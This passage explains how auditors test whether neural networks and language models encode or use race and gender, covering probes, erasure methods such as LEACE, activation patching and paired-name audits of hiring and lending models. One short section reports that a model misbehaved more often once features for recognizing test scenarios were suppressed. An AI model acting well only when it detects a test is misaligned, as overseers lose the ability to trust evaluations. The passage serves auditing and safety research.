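The choice can change the conclusion. In RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, plain subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech faded in the later layers. Hewitt and colleagues found that only the part available from the words themselves had faded, while the part that depends on context lasted into deeper layers. An auditor who relied on subtraction could similarly conclude that a network discards information about race when it keeps the part that zip code does not reveal.

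### Separating the network from the probe

A powerful probe can learn the answers itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this effect in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random, and trained probes to predict these labels from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. ELMo could not have learned the random labels, so a probe could succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label.

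| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on real labels minus its accuracy on meaningless ones. The three probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the 1,000-unit probe would have scored nearly as well on meaningless labels.

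*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks do not resemble language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so no model can do better than memorizing each word's label. Researchers still use control tasks. For example, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) used selectivity in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* to track when language models acquire 12 concepts during training.

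An auditor could run a control task for gender by assigning random "genders" to first names. If the probe learns these as easily as the real ones, the activations identify the name, and the probe may have supplied the link between name and gender. That result would weaken the evidence that the model works out gender. It would not support a claim by the lender that nobody could recover gender from the activations, because the probe recovered it.

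### Information that the task does not need

Networks also encode information that doesn't help with their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. They trained one version on ordinary sentence pairs and another on the same number of pairs with every main verb in the past tense, so that tense could not help. They then trained probes to tell past tense from present. For one type of network, the probe's accuracy was 82.93% on the first version and 82.79% on the second, compared with 50% for guessing.

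Much of this information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word, which the networks took from earlier training on other text. When the networks started with random embeddings instead, accuracy fell to about 63% in both versions. This is still above chance, even though the second version did not need tense for its task.

In a simpler experiment, networks judged whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c at random into half the strings. Probes detected the c well above chance, even though it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks did the task equally well, but probes detected the c in them less reliably. A lender that builds on a large pretrained model can therefore expect it to encode facts about applicants that are irrelevant to whether they will default.

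### User attributes in language models

In 2024, Chen and colleagues used linear probes on the activations of the language model Llama-2-Chat-13B to predict its users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The probes scored between 0.91 and 0.98, which the researchers took as evidence that the model builds an internal picture of its user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the predictions without a language model. A simple classifier that used only short sequences of words and letters from the users' messages also scored between 0.91 and 0.98. The original scores are therefore no evidence of an internal picture, though the model may still have one. They do show that the model had access to information about its users, as would anyone who read the messages.

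How researchers elicit the activations can also affect the result. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) inserts the sentence "I think the [attribute] of this user is" at several points in a conversation and trains its probes on the activations that follow. A probe may then detect a guess that the model makes only because the inserted sentence prompts it to.

Probes can recover attributes that users never state. *Probing Latent Colombian Identity Inferences in Qwen2.5-7B with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti that decoded gender, race and socioeconomic status from indirect cues with an AUC of up to 0.995. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) compared probes for explicit mentions of race with probes for indirect cues such as language or country, and found that the two relied on only partly overlapping sets of neurons. The first set included neurons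 for words like "Asian" and "black", and the second included neurons for countries such as Haiti and Nigeria. An auditor who trains a probe on explicit mentions could therefore miss race that a model has inferred from indirect cues.

*It's How You Ask* (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B on messages that varied separately in the name at the end and in whether the language was associated with women or men. At the best layer, a probe could tell female from male names 71.7% of the time, but the names had no effect on the model's outputs. Probes detected the language style more than 97% of the time, and style did affect the outputs. An auditor would therefore be wrong to conclude from the name probe that the model used the name's gender. Testing only names would also miss the effect of style, which acts as a proxy for gender.

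*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) found a similar separation in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. Removing internal features that supported a toxicity probe but not the choice of the next word lowered the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. The separation was less complete for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the next word in 25% of cases.

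### Testing the inputs for proxies

An auditor without white-box access can still measure what the inputs reveal. Lenders already screen features for proxies, but they often use averages such as correlation, which can miss a feature that reveals race for only a few people. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes flagging a feature if any region of its values contains a large enough share of one group. A region could be one zip code or one decile of applicants' income.

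The threshold depends on the size of the group. Let π be the group's share of all applicants. Let B be the strength of evidence required, meaning how many times more common the region must be among members of the group than among everyone else. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a person in such a region belongs to the group are B × π/(1 − π). Converting these odds to a share gives the threshold

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

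With B = 19 and π = 0.03, T = 0.57/1.54, or about 37%. The test flags a feature if a group that is 3% of all applicants makes up at least 37% of some region. For a group that is half of all applicants, the same B gives a threshold of 95%. If a lender used 95% for every group, a feature would need B ≈ 614 to count as a proxy for the 3% group, and the lender would rarely find one.

In one of Sharma's simulations, 1% of people had a yes-or-no feature. At the strongest setting, 92% of the people with the feature belonged to a group that made up 20% of the population, but the feature's correlation with the group was only 0.19 and its AUC was 0.51. The test also detects the 1,024 segregated zip codes described earlier, which score only 0.1 on Datta and colleagues' two-way measure of association.

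The lender has to choose B and the size of the regions. If every region contains one person, the largest share is always 100% and the test flags everything. Sharma suggests basing B on features that practitioners already accept, such as credit scores, even though these differ between groups. This makes a lender's screening more consistent, but a lender could also set B so high that no feature it values will reach it.

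Lenders rarely know applicants' race, so they often estimate it from surname and address. These estimates pull the group's share in each region toward the average. In Sharma's example, a region where the group's true share is 95% appears to have a share of 86%. Sharma lowers the threshold to compensate, but the correction fails for any feature used to make the estimate. Zip code, probably the best-known proxy, is often one of these features.

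Sharma works for Upstart, an AI lending marketplace that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. The paper discloses this and acknowledges its main technical limit, that the test examines only one feature at a time. In the two-column example, half the people with each value of C₁ have A = 1, and the same is true of C₂. Both columns pass the test, although together they reveal A completely.

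This limit also affects Sharma's alternative to deleting a flagged feature, which is to add a correction computed from the other features. In census data from California, people recorded as "some other race" were overrepresented among those with the least education. One version of the correction cut the largest share from 29% to 16% and kept about three quarters of what education contributed to predicting income. The income model receives the corrected feature instead of the original, but it also receives all the features that determine the correction. A flexible enough model could therefore recompute the correction and subtract it to recover the original exactly.

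### What decoding can establish in an audit

If a model truly had no access to some information, that would support a strong claim that it doesn't use it. For example, if a model's inputs, taken together, contain no information about race in the population, then by the data processing inequality nothing the model computes from them does either, so its approval rates cannot differ by race.

A failed probe is much weaker evidence, because the inequality does not hold for usable information. In the two-column example, logistic regression can extract none of the information from the inputs but all of it from the next layer. The same can happen in the middle of a network. Ivanova and colleagues point out that the steps between layers are mostly nonlinear, so later layers may extract information that a linear probe could not.

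Xu and colleagues tested this with features they had trained to hide sensitive attributes, such as gender and age, from one class of probes. Other classes could usually extract more information about those attributes. In one case, a small neural network recovered the attribute with an AUC of 0.857 from features trained to defeat a different class. If a developer trains a model to defeat a certain probe, that probe's failure is therefore very little evidence that the information is unavailable.

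A probe can also fail for lack of data. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) describes an auditor who wants to certify that a language model does not encode gender stereotypes. On a realistic collection of sentences, most of which mention no demographic attribute, a probe has an AUC of 0.70. On a hundred sentences with fewer cues, the same probe on the same model has an AUC of 0.55, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, calls the general problem "detection–absence asymmetry", meaning that a failure to detect something is evidence only about the instrument and the population tested. Sion recommends positive controls, which test whether the probe finds information known to be there.

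A lender could defensibly report that linear probes trained on 50,000 applications from 2026 recovered race from the model's final layer no better than chance, and that the same probes detected a weak signal the auditor had planted. This result would apply only to linear probes, that layer and that year's applicants.

A successful probe shows that information is available to a model, but not that the model depends on it. Hewitt argues that availability still matters for networks that other people will adapt, because the next version may use information that the current one doesn't. This is a good reason for a lender to probe a pretrained model before fine-tuning it.

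A regulator that banned access to an attribute would not have to determine whether a model depends on it. But because detailed inputs reveal most attributes, the ban would rule out most models, including one that reads full applications and approves everyone. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) notes that advertisers have inferred gender, age and income from search queries and browsing histories for more than two decades, and that researchers have recovered age and gender from the style of blog posts. To comply, a lender would have to discard inputs until the rest of the application could not predict race, and income would probably be among the first inputs discarded.

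## Evidence from changing the model's internal states

A probe may find race in a lender's neural network even if the network's decisions don't depend on race. To test for dependence, researchers run the network on an application, change the activations at one layer, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. If the output changes, it depended on whatever the edit altered, but it is hard to alter race and nothing else.

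### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for whether a network's activations represent a property of the input. The activations must carry information about the property, so that a probe can predict the property from them. The network must use this information to do its task. And the activations must be able to misrepresent the property, so that the network treats an input as having a property it lacks.

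Harding would test for use by editing the activations so that every probe that plausibly resembles how later layers read them predicts the property less confidently. Probes for all other properties should give nearly the same outputs as before. If the network's output then gets worse in the expected way, the network uses the information. Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the model uses the information that the subject is singular, erasing it should bring the two probabilities closer together. If the model switches to "was" instead, the edit has probably damaged something else. No experiment can check every probe and every other property, so real tests only approximate this ideal.

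A researcher can test for misrepresentation by editing the activations toward the true value and checking whether the output improves. For example, BERT, a language model from 2018, might classify "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because its activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. If so, editing them to represent the word as a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

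A credit model that infers race from zip code may also represent a white applicant from a mostly Black area as Black and reject the application for that reason. The decision then depends on the inferred race, even though the inference is wrong.

To verify a claim of non-use, auditors also need to count the decisions that change when the information is removed. Removing race from a credit model could reverse many decisions but leave its accuracy unchanged, if the new decisions are wrong as often as the old ones. An auditor who compared only accuracy would then wrongly conclude that the model did not use race.

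### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea of removing a property into a procedure. The procedure removes directions, which are weighted combinations of the numbers in a layer's activations, by giving each combination the same value for every input.

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations at one layer.
2. Remove the directions that the probe relies on. Train another probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common answer.
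3. Pass the edited activations to the rest of the network and measure how its output changes.
4. Start again from the original activations and remove the same number of random directions. If this does as much damage, the first result is no evidence that the network used the property.
5. Add the correct value of the property back to the edited activations, retrain the last part of the network, and see whether performance recovers. If it doesn't, the edit removed more than the property.

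They applied this to several grammatical properties in BERT. The task was to predict a word from the activations at its position. The word was included in the network's input, so accuracy started at 94%.

| Property | Most common answer | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removing the property | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 31.8% | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
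| Type of named entity | 86.1% | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical role | 11.4% | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could identify where phrases started, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's predictions. The paper's main result is that, across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much removing a property affected predictions.

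The last row is less informative than it looks. To erase grammatical roles, the procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing that many random directions did almost as much damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three properties and found that random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of them. It then tested two more precise erasers, which removed at most 45 directions. With these, random removal had almost no effect, while removing each property still lowered accuracy.

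Removing information about the 12 parts of speech also had a smaller effect with the eraser called LEACE. It lowered BERT's accuracy by only 4 percentage points, compared with 32 in the original study. An auditor who uses erasure to measure how much a model relies on race may therefore be partly measuring how much other information the eraser destroyed.

### What linear erasure guarantees

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) describes an eraser that prevents every linear predictor from detecting a property while changing the activations as little as possible. It relies on a proof that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess if and only if the average activations are the same for every value of the property. The result applies to average loss under any convex loss function, including those normally used to train probes.

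One direction of the proof uses the fact that, for a linear predictor and a convex loss, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average activations. If Black and white applicants have the same average activations, the predictor can do no better than give all of them the same answer.

To make the averages equal, LEACE replaces the activations h with

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

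Here μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions that covary with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a property with two values, LEACE removes at most one direction (*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, 2026).

Activations can carry a lot of information about race even when their averages are the same for each group. Suppose a layer has a single activation, which is 0 for every white applicant, 1 for three quarters of Black applicants and −3 for the rest. Both groups average 0, so LEACE changes nothing. But a model that rejects everyone whose activation is above 0.5 would reject 75% of Black applicants and no white ones. If the groups are equally large, the same cutoff would identify race correctly 87.5% of the time.

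This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about average loss, not cutoffs. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the related point that a linear score can still be useful for ranking people when the averages are equal. In the example, a random Black applicant has a higher activation than a random white one 75% of the time. Neural networks apply nonlinear steps similar to cutoffs between their layers, so later layers may be able to recover the information LEACE leaves behind.

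### Swapping activations between cases

Patching replaces some activations from one run with those from another. An auditor could run the model on two applications that differ only in the applicant's name, then rerun the second with some of the activations from the first. If the decision moves toward the first application's, the replaced activations carried some of the name's effect. The auditor can repeat this at different layers and positions to find where the effect passes through the network.

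Patching doesn't require a probe, and it swaps in values that the network itself produced. But it requires pairs of inputs that differ only in the property of interest. These are easy to make for a pronoun in a short sentence, but much harder for race in a credit file, where address, school and income may all carry information about race. Harding adds that the method assumes the network represented the first input correctly. If the network represented a Black applicant as white, patching in that applicant's activations tests the wrong value.

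### A study that separates encoded from used features

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) applies erasure on a larger scale. An EEG records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, and clinicians have long described these recordings with features such as the strength of each frequency band. The study tested 63 features in three neural networks on five tasks, including detecting depression, stress and seizures, for a total of 945 combinations.

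For each feature, the researchers trained linear probes at all 12 layers and chose the layer where the feature was easiest to predict. Among other conditions for counting a feature as encoded, the probe had to explain at least 4% of the feature's variance and do better than probes trained on shuffled or random values.

The researchers then removed the directions that covaried with the feature, using a simplified version of LEACE, and measured the network's performance on held-out recordings. They counted the feature as used if performance fell by a statistically significant amount, after correcting for testing 63 features, and fell more than when they removed random directions.

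| Result | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded and used | 648 | 68.6% |
| Encoded only | 199 | 21.1% |
| Not encoded | 98 | 10.4% |

So in about a quarter of the cases where a probe found the feature, the study did not find that the network used it. But "encoded only" is a weaker finding than non-use, for three reasons.

First, only a fall in performance counts as evidence of use. In one network, removing most families of features slightly improved stress detection. The removals must have changed the network's outputs, but these features could still be classed as "encoded only".

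Second, some test sets were small. The one for stress had 192 recordings, so the study could easily have missed small effects. On this task, it found 6 used features in one network and 47 in another. That difference may be real, or it may be partly due to chance.

Third, the eraser may not have removed the feature. To check, the researchers trained a new probe on the edited activations. They also ran the eraser on shuffled and random feature values. The recorded results did not affect which features counted as used.

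The "used" label can also be wrong. Some of the features are strongly correlated (above 0.8), so removing one also removes much of another. For example, if a credit model relies on zip code, erasing race may change its decisions by removing information about geography.

### Race and gender in hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) edited language models that screen job applicants. They took 111 résumés from people in information technology, varied the names to signal race and gender, and asked the models whether to invite each candidate for an interview. Every prompt also included one of four warnings against bias.

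With short, simple prompts, the models showed little bias. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. The bias consistently favored Black over white candidates and women over men. It appeared in commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet and in models with public weights.

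To find a direction for race, Karvonen and Marks ran a separate set of synthetic texts through the models with public weights. They computed the average activations for texts about white people and for texts about Black people, took the difference, and rescaled it. They did the same for gender. While a model read a résumé, they moved its activations along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups' averages, at every layer. Setting the activations along these directions to zero had left some models, such as Gemma-3, unable to give valid answers.

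After the edit, the gaps were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma-2 and Mistral, and by 1% to 3.7% for Gemma-3. Encouragingly, directions from synthetic texts worked on real résumés, which doesn't always happen. Karvonen and Marks cite another 2025 study by Nguyen and Tan, which removed about half the racial bias from two smaller models but generalized poorly to new prompts.

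Karvonen and Marks also tested résumés without names. Some listed an alumni group from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, and others listed one from Georgetown or Emory. The models' decisions were biased here as well, and the edit reduced the bias. They acknowledge that a college may also signal prestige or region. Their best evidence that race matters is that an edit using a race direction from unrelated texts reduced the bias. So the models probably inferred race from the college, though the direction may also represent other things that correlate with race.

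The study compares average interview rates, so its results do not show that race affects fewer than 1% of the edited models' decisions. If changing the name gained an interview for 5% of candidates and lost one for another 5%, the average rates would be equal, but race would have affected 10% of decisions.

### Whether a model recognizes that it is being tested

AI developers have a similar problem when a model can tell a safety test from real use, because it may behave well only in the test. According to Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers suppressed internal features related to recognizing artificial scenarios and repeated some of the tests. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often.

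This suggests that the good behavior depended partly on recognizing the test. If the behavior had not changed, a conclusion would have been much harder to draw, since the model might have recognized tests through features the researchers had not found.

### Why "no change" is weak evidence

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of studying models' internals. A removal test that finds no change can easily produce this false confidence.

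One reason is that a network may have backup pathways. If it stores race in several places, removing one copy may not change any decisions, as in the three-copies model. Some backups become active only after an edit. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes parts of GPT-2, an early language model, that start copying a name into the answer once researchers disable the parts that normally do so.

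The eraser may also leave information behind. After Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers could often recover it, with accuracy only about 6 to 13 percentage points lower than without the edit. Later layers can't create information, so it must have survived in a form that linear probes couldn't read, or in the markers around each text, which the researchers hadn't edited.

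When an edit that removes race also damages other information, the model usually looks more dependent on race than it is, but the damage can also hide dependence. Suppose removing race alone would raise the approval rate for Black applicants by 3 percentage points, but the edit also damages information about income, which lowers the rate by 3 points. An auditor who looks only at the approval rate would see no change, even though the model uses race.

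Patching can mislead in the other direction, and suggest that a model uses race when it doesn't. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this kind of illusion in 2023. In a simple case, a layer computes three numbers:

- r is 1 for Black applicants and 0 for white ones.
- d is 0 for everyone.
- s is a score based on income.

The output is 2d + s, so race has no effect on it. Suppose an auditor takes a white applicant and patches in the sum r + d from a Black applicant, leaving the difference r − d unchanged. The sum rises from 0 to 1, so r and d both become 1/2, and the output rises from s to s + 1. The output rises because the edit activated d, which is never active for real applicants, but the auditor could conclude that the model rewards Black applicants. Patching r alone would have correctly shown no effect. A lender that trusted the first result might put a lot of effort into removing a dependence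 that doesn't exist.

### Making the test more convincing

Researchers can deal with backups by editing several places at once. Belrose and colleagues erased a property at every layer. Each edit changes what the next layer receives, so they fitted the eraser for one layer and applied it before fitting the next. When they erased parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA-7B, its error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random directions left the error at 0.69, so the model relied heavily on parts of speech. With an older eraser the error rose to 3.24, and they conclude that using this eraser alone would have led them to overestimate the effect.

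Patching several places together is harder because the auditor has to choose which ones, and twenty places can be combined in more than a million ways. Patching everything at a layer avoids that choice, but it replaces the layer's information about the whole application, so it can't isolate the effect of race.

Stronger erasers try to remove more than differences in averages. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes groups having equal average activations over the whole population from having equal averages within each outcome of the task. Suppose Black applicants who will repay have an activation of 1 and white applicants who will repay have −1, while the signs are reversed for those who will default. If half of each racial group will repay, the groups' overall averages are equal. But a later layer that can predict repayment can use that prediction to recover race from the activation.

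Other methods are meant to make the activations fully independent of the property. This would solve the problem but is difficult. Belrose and colleagues note that erasers designed against one type of nonlinear reader have not worked well against others. They conjecture that no practical method can stop every nonlinear reader without destroying useful information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the activations could contain the property in encrypted form.

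Auditors can also check whether a removal test would detect reliance if it existed. Before concluding that a lender's model doesn't use race, an auditor could train a copy that does, for example by lowering the recorded repayment rates of Black applicants in its training data. After confirming that race affects the copy's decisions, the auditor runs the same removal test on it. If removing race changes nothing, the test has missed reliance that the auditor knows is there, so it can't show that the original model doesn't use race. By training copies that rely on race less and less, the auditor can find the smallest effect the test detects. The auditor could then report that the test would have caught reliance affecting 1% of decisions, which is more informative than reporting that no effect was found.

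This works only to the extent that the planted reliance resembles reliance learned in the original training. An auditor who plants it with a short round of extra training may create it along one easily found direction, whereas the original training could have spread it across many. The auditor should therefore plant it in several ways, including through proxies and with backups.

### Running the edited model

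Besides using the edit to study the original model, a lender can deploy the edited model. It then matters whether the edited model's decisions depend on race, whether or not the original's did.

It is often easier to show that an edited model does not use race than to show this for the original model. If an edit made all the activations at some layer independent of race, and every later computation used only those activations, then approval rates could not differ by race. The lender would not have to understand what the original model did. It would need to know the race of a sample of applicants to fit the eraser, but not the race of the people it scores, since LEACE applies the same formula to everyone.

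LEACE does not guarantee independence, and it equalizes the averages only for the population the lender used to fit it. If next year's applicants come from different cities, their averages may differ again.

Retraining can also undo much of the benefit. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, which a classifier used to predict people's professions. Erasure reduced the average gap between the classifier's rates of correct answers for men and women in the same profession from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they retrained the classifier on the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158. A linear probe still could not detect gender, but the new classifier treated men and women differently by other means. A lender that regularly updates its scoring layer would have to repeat the tests after every update,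 even if the eraser stayed the same.

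## Evidence from changing the input

An auditor who cannot see inside a lender's model can still test whether its decisions depend on a protected attribute. In a paired test, the auditor submits two applications that are identical except for a sign of that attribute, such as the applicant's name, and compares the decisions.

Economists developed this method to study human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) traces it to a 2004 experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and again found a gap in favor of white-sounding names. An employer would notice the same résumé arriving under two names, so these experiments can only estimate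 average differences. With a model that keeps no record of earlier queries, an auditor can submit the same résumé under both names and find out whether a particular decision would change.

### Audits of language models

Gao and colleagues applied the design to 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real postings for entry-level jobs, wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each, and asked every model whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. Here are four of the models:

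| Model (release) | Only the white-named candidate invited | Only the Black-named candidate invited | Gap in favor of white names | Pairs with different decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | +2.12 points | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 points | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | −0.14 points | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | 193 | 354 | −0.67 points | 2.3% |

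The oldest model favored white names. Every model from 2024 or later either favored Black names or had no significant gap.

GPT-5.4-mini's decision differed in 1,775 of 24,024 pairs, but it has no significant gap because the reversals in the two directions nearly cancel. Gemma-4-31B has a significant gap, although less than a third as many of its decisions differed. An employer can cite the gap to support a claim of equal treatment on average, but needs the last column to be close to zero to claim that the name doesn't affect individual decisions.

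Race may not explain all 1,775 reversals. Two different white names might also get different decisions, and some reversals may be random, since Gao and colleagues scored each application only once. A control that compares two names from the same group would help separate these effects.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) included such a control for rankings. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In each field they put 40 names on the same 12 profiles and asked the models to rate applicants, make yes-or-no decisions, or rank four applicants at a time. None of the 36 comparisons they planned in advance was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting rates was −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to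 0.2.

They also planted known disparities in the triage rankings to test whether their method could detect them. It estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. The null result is therefore good evidence against large effects but much weaker evidence against small ones.

The format of the question can create a disparity by itself. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, asked nine models to choose between pairs of résumés. When the models had to pick one, some ethnic groups appeared severely disadvantaged, with a selection rate 0.39 times that of the Anglo comparison group. But the models were mostly picking whichever résumé came first. When ties were allowed, most models called at least 94% of the pairs a tie. This suggests that the disparity came from the format. However, an employer with one interview slot has to break ties, and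 a test that allows ties doesn't measure how a model would break them.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested Gemma-3-12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. Average approval rates were equal, but the difference between the activations for Black and white names grew from layer to layer. Adding the average difference, multiplied by between 5 and 40, to the activations in the middle layers reversed nearly all decisions in one direction. Ordinary applications are unlikely to produce such activations, so the experiment shows that race could affect the model's decisions under some conditions, but not that it affected the decisions on the original applications.

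They also found that a second language model could reword the instructions, without asking for biased decisions, until Gemma became biased against applicants with Black-sounding names. A finding of no bias therefore applies only to the instructions the auditor tested, and a lender that rewrites its prompt needs a new test.

### What a clean result proves

The earlier example of 3,000 applications is one case of a general formula. If an auditor changes the name on n independently drawn applications and no decision changes, the 95% upper bound on the share of decisions that would change is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 5%:

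p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. With 3,000 pairs the bound is 0.1%, so if the lender decides a million applications, up to 1,000 decisions could still depend on the name. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million pairs. If one of the 3,000 decisions changes, the bound rises to about 0.16%, and the claim that the name never matters is false.

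The n in this formula is the number of independent cases. An auditor could get 3,000 pairs by trying 250 pairs of names on each of 12 applications, but n would still be 12. Even if no output changed, the name could matter for as many as 22% of applications. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that using 12 profiles per field limits how far their results generalize.

The bound also applies only to the kind of case sampled. The models that Karvonen and Marks tested looked unbiased until the prompts included details about the employer. In Chen and Xiao's study, every candidate met all the mandatory requirements, and most models shortlisted everyone. Such a test can't reveal much about borderline candidates, for whom a small effect is most likely to change the decision. An auditor can sample more cases near the cutoff, but the bound then applies only to borderline candidates.

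An auditor also has to test the whole system. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) studied hiring systems in which a language model first summarizes each résumé. Résumés that differed only in the name received slightly different summaries, which made the later hiring decisions less stable. An auditor who changed the name only in the final step, and kept the summary fixed, would miss this effect.

### Random outputs

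Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same application can get different decisions on different runs. Suppose a model approves a borderline applicant 50% of the time under either name. If the auditor runs each version once, the two decisions will differ half the time, even though the name has no effect. Now suppose the model approves the applicant 60% of the time under one name and 50% under the other. The decisions will still differ half the time, because 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5.

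To tell these two models apart, the auditor has to run each version many times and compare the approval rates. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% requires almost 400 runs of each version. Setting the model's temperature to zero reduces this randomness, but Vohra and Ravikiran point out that it does not guarantee identical outputs.

It is easy to make mistakes even with repeated runs. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) describe an error in their own earlier draft. They had divided the range of scores across six demographic groups by the difference between two runs of the same case, and got about 2.4. Most of this seemingly substantial disparity arose because they compared a range of six values with a range of two. For normally distributed noise, the average range of six values is 2.25 times that of two.

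Across 7,909 decisions, the corrected method detected a small effect in hiring, between 0.16 and 0.31 times the standard deviation of the noise between runs. Names that suggested white men received the lowest scores.

### Signs that the test leaves in place

Changing the name on an application leaves other signs of race, such as dialect, school and address. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models made racist decisions based on dialect alone. In Chen and Xiao's study, the résumés had no names and listed the same languages, but models could still identify the candidate's ethnic background about 76% of the time from descriptions of community work and interests. Yet their scores for minority and Anglo candidates differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100, so the models had access to ethnicity, but it had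 no detectable effect on the scores.

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, examined about 80,000 personal loans from an American online lender whose model excluded race and gender. The model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. Including race and gender in the model could have corrected both errors. A paired test that changed only race or gender would have found no effect on the model's output and missed these errors.

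An auditor can change the other signs too, swapping a school or a neighborhood as easily as a name, but these may also carry information that the employer has a good reason to use. The resulting applications may be unrealistic, like a résumé with a man's name and a degree from a women's college. As with the three copies, a changed decision on such a résumé may reveal a dependence that affects no real applicant. This is less of a problem when only the name changes, since most résumés remain plausible.

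*PopResume* avoids unrealistic combinations by drawing whole résumés from population statistics. Yu and colleagues generated 60,884 résumés for five occupations and had language and vision models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, score each one from 0 to 100. They then estimated how much race affected the scores through qualifications, which is permitted, and through names and addresses, which is forbidden.

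For accountants, the total effect of race on GPT-4o-mini's scores was 0.12 points in favor of white applicants, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But qualifications raised white applicants' scores by 1.22 points relative to others, and names and addresses lowered them by 1.12. An auditor who compared only the two groups' scores would have missed both effects.

Yu and colleagues also found a direct effect, one that doesn't pass through qualifications, names or addresses, in 49 of the 80 cases without photographs. They conclude that the models inferred race or gender and used it. This is puzzling because a model that sees only the résumé can respond to race only through what the résumé contains. A more likely explanation is that the analysis sorted names, states and education levels into a few broad categories. If a model responds to differences between two surnames in the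 same category, the analysis can count this as a direct effect.

Photographs, by contrast, convey race and gender outside the fields in the analysis. Adding them noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. In the most extreme case, adding photographs to résumés for construction laborers raised the direct effect in favor of men from 0.14 to 7.36 points in one vision model.

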